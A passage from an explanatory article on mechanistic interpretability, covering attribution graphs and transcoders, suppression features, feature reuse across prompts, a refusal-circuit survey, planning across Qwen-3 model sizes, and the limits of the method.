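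Other suppression is harder to explain. In the late layers, the researchers often saw features that are typically active just before a certain token but make that token less likely. On the Dallas prompt, for example, one feature lowers the score for "Austin" while the "say Austin" features raise it. These may regulate the model's confidence. If "Austin" has a score of 5 and its only rival a score of 2, its probability is about 95%. Taking 1 point off "Austin" reduces that to 88% without changing the answer. (These scores are invented.)

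A similar feature in the rhyming poem makes "rabbit" less likely but the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely, so it doesn't simply suppress the word. Earlier studies found single neurons in a range of models that also seem to adjust confidence. Lindsey and colleagues don't know exactly what the features do, why they are so common or why they are prominent only in late layers.

Even two features that look alike can promote and suppress quite different things. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner reported an example in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a set of preliminary results. They asked a model for the colour of grass and compared two features active on the same token. Both responded to text about green and promoted words for green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect.

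The two features differed in which features they influenced next. The one that mattered connected to features for naming colours, including a "say green" feature, while the other connected to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that represent colours in software. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, inhibiting this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

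Goel and colleagues then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when they inhibited it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to have this effect, and scored the position of the right feature from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so guessing would average 0.5. Claude averaged 0.457 when given only passages on which each feature was active. The average improved to 0.381 when they added the features that each one influences, and to 0.355 when they also added the output tokens it promotes.

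The improvement is modest, and ten groups is a small sample. The researchers also ranked connections with rescaled global weights, which can miss suppression, so the ranking probably shows more about what a feature promotes than what it suppresses.

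## How far the patterns hold for other prompts, models and methods

Two features for green can look alike and still affect different answers, so similar features on two prompts do not prove that the model uses the same circuit on both. To show that a pattern is general, researchers need evidence that it recurs on other prompts, recurs in other models, and still appears when they use a different method. A circuit could appear on thousands of prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku but in no other model, or it could appear in every model examined only because the transcoders create it.

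### Reuse across prompts

The clearest case of reuse involves a lookup table feature from the 36+59 problem, the one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found that this feature was also active on many passages that weren't arithmetic problems. One was a table of astronomical measurements in which earlier measurement periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The latest period began at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45.

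Another passage cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph for "1995" contained five features that also appear in simple addition problems, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the "6+9" feature with one for "9+9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. Most of the effect passed through later features for the sum, as it does in ordinary addition. The team doesn't know how the model determines that a citation calls for addition, or how it selects the numbers to add.

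The refusal study covered far more prompts. The researchers built graphs for 200 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public test set, and ranked the features by average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and the global weights showed strong connections between them. Because the requests came from an existing test set, this study is closer to a survey than the hand-picked cases are. But an average does not show how many of the 200 prompts a particular feature mattered for.

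In the global weights, features for specific harms, such as backdoors in hacking, promote general "harmful request" features. The specific features are active mostly in ordinary text, and the general ones mostly in chats. Transcoders trained only on pretraining text, the general text a model first learns from, had very few refusal features. Lindsey's team suggests that the model learns about separate harms during pretraining and that later training connects them to refusal. The shortage of refusal features is weak evidence for this, because a transcoder trained without chats could easily miss refusal features that the model does have.

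### When a shared feature does different work

Many features combine several ideas, and different parts of their meaning matter on different prompts. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas. The legal part of its meaning has little to do with naming the state capital, but it could be essential for a question about Texan courts. The feature would appear in the graphs for both prompts but play a different role in each.

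The same computation can lead to different outputs. Claude completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph, the "4+5" features promote "9" as the answer, which would be wrong. They also combine with features that represent the type of expression to promote a later step that multiplies 9 by 3. The graph suggests that the model reuses the same addition features for final answers and intermediate steps, while other features determine which use prevails.

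Some recurring circuits are "boring". Any two addition problems, for example, will share features that detect numbers and features that promote numbers in general. The model needs these features, but they don't explain why it answers 95 rather than 96. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing similar prompts and setting aside the features active on all of them. That would remove much of the boring circuitry, but it could also remove an interesting step that all the prompts share.

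### Why sharing is hard to count

Feature splitting, in which a transcoder learns several narrow features where a researcher would expect one broad one, causes the opposite error by hiding sharing that exists. Ameisen's team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but found none. The features also became narrower as the transcoders grew larger.

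Lindsey and colleagues call the amount of sharing they observe a lower bound because a transcoder can split one mechanism into several features. Suppose the model uses a single mechanism to produce "during" on all twelve prompts, and the transcoder splits it into four features that are each active on three. Counting shared features would then suggest that no mechanism covers more than three prompts. Grouping the four features into a supernode would fix the count, but someone has to decide by hand which features belong together. The bound also assumes that a shared feature plays the same role on every prompt, and the Texas and "4+5" examples show that this isn't always true.

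How often a pattern occurs is even harder to estimate, because the published cases are ones the team could interpret. Suppose the team could interpret a quarter of its graphs, and a pattern appeared in 90% of those. Its overall frequency would be 22.5% (0.25 × 0.9) if it never occurred on the remaining prompts, and 97.5% (22.5% + 75%) if it always did.

The failures are unlikely to be a random sample. When Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the letters and capitals in a request for password-stealing software, Claude refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal. If the model tends to process unusual text with unusual circuits, the prompts that researchers can interpret will make it look more uniform than it is.

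### Other models

In the O'Reilly interview, Ameisen said that every weight changes from one model to the next, but that models trained as helpful assistants will have similar concepts. Claude's concepts of basketball and Michael Jordan use overlapping groups of neurons, for example, and he expected "similar overlap in most models". This claim is about which concepts lie close together, and two models could have the same overlap but still use different circuits to answer a question about Jordan.

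A 2025 joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind gives some direct evidence about circuits. Their replications had reproduced many of the original findings. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph for Gemma 2 2B on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The model activated "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, and the graph also had shortcuts from Dallas straight to Austin. So a much weaker model from another company combines a two-step route with a shortcut, as Claude does. But the prompt is nearly identical to the one used on Claude, so the result can't show how often Gemma reasons this way.

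*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) is the most systematic comparison. Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits in five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, which have between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They counted a model as planning only if its internal representation of a word caused it both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning).

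Their simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". All five models chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time. The difference was in "an", the less common article:

| Parameters | Success when "an" is correct | Planning features when "an" is correct |
|---|---|---|
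| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | None; they always choose "a" | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Partial, and better in the larger model | Far fewer active on failures than on successes |
| 14 billion | Above 80% | Many active on both successes and failures |

Setting the planning features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". On prompts where a model had wrongly chosen "a", raising these features to five times their normal activation greatly improved its choice, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features did not help. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, the effects were much weaker. The "accountant" features therefore influence the article both directly and through intermediate features for "a" and "an", which is another example of convergent paths, in a different family of models and on a different task.

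Rhyming couplets gave a less familiar result. The researchers collected 985 first lines and had each model write a second. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, and its graphs typically showed little planning at the start of the second line. Late in that line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" caused the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound.

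Hanna and Ameisen tested for planning by suppressing the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and adding features for a different one. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning. If the models had also planned backward, the new second line should have led up to the new rhyme better than the original second line did. The researchers removed the last word from both versions and steered the models towards the new rhyme again. The models were about equally likely to produce that rhyme after either version.

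Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, often wrote whole lines that led up to an injected word. Scale may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different kinds of transcoder, and the Haiku study injected words while the Qwen study injected sounds. The Qwen models showed traces of shorter-range planning. In a small minority of couplets, a "say night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers added such features while the models continued children's stories, the larger models more often wrote a whole phrase to fit the feature's word, although few attempts worked fully.

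Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models have separate planning abilities rather than a single planning circuit. These abilities seem to depend on model size and on how common and difficult the task is. The same arrangement recurs, in which features for a planned word promote features that shape the words before it. A list of common structures can therefore apply to another model even if that model lacks a particular ability.

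All these models are small or old by current standards. By December 2026, Claude 3.5 Haiku was more than two years old. Hanna and Ameisen note that the scarcity of open transcoders for large models has limited this kind of work. Ameisen also told O'Reilly that his team had not studied in depth how reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, differ from other models.

Newer models may plan more. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant". In some forms of reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this puts more pressure on a model to plan, but they did not test the idea.

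### What the method may create or hide

Of the listed patterns, long-range connections depend most obviously on the tool, since cross-layer features can compress a chain of steps into one edge. The Gemma replication helps show whether shortcuts also come from cross-layer features. Its software library at first supported only per-layer transcoders, and the Dallas graph probably came from that version. If so, cross-layer features can't be the whole explanation for the shortcut to Austin.

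Because attribution graphs freeze attention, they can't explain induction heads, which are pairs of attention heads that find the last time something appeared in a text and copy what came next. In the Latent Space interview, Ameisen said induction heads seem to occur in every model, which gives them a better claim to be universal than anything on the list of ten. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt". The graph linked the first "Sally" to the answer "Sally", but it couldn't show that the model attended to the first "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it.

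The same gap affects harder questions. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Claude picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text following "(b)" but omitted the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers had to look for that step by hand. They found three "correct answer" features, and interventions showed that these played a crucial role.

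Freezing attention may also exaggerate the pattern of attention acting in early layers. A late-layer feature on an earlier token might matter only because it draws attention to that token. The graph has no edges for this kind of influence, so pruning would remove the feature, and the earlier token would seem to matter only in earlier layers.

Even where a graph traces an influence, the replacement model may respond differently from the original. Ameisen's team made matching changes to both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the effects was about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The effects then diverged further from layer to layer, more in size than in direction. Claims about long chains of features therefore need more support from experiments on the original model than claims about neighbouring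 steps.

Sparse features may also break one mechanism into many. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs for addition show lookup tables. In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures because they are trained to preserve information but not its shape. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since the helix also supports separate calculations of a number's size and last digit. When the researchers changed one of Claude's two arithmetic paths, the other stayed mostly intact, so the separation between them is unlikely to come entirely from the transcoder.

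*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, tested the method on a task whose mechanism researchers already partly understood. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, whatever the starting year. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, built a graph for this one prompt, and then examined the most influential features on about 100 starting years.

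The transcoder found relevant features without the earlier study's elaborate experiments, but the features were less tidy than that study's neurons. One promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another affected the output only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and a third only when it was 11. A fourth promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help in choosing a later year. Goodfire suggests that combining results from many prompts might remove some of these unhelpful features.

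Researchers can check whether a pattern comes from the cross-layer transcoder by looking for it with other units. Hanna and Ameisen found their planning features with per-layer transcoders, so finding features for planned words doesn't require a cross-layer transcoder. They also point to recent work suggesting that researchers can trace circuits through individual neurons. That would make models easier to compare, because no one would have to train a transcoder for each.

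In their section of the joint report, Ameisen, Michael Hanna and Owen Lewis call attribution graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. To go beyond single prompts, they propose merging graphs from many prompts, or training replacement models that preserve the relationships between inputs. Feature splitting makes merging difficult because the same step can appear as a different node in each graph, so a method that matches only identical features would treat one mechanism as several.
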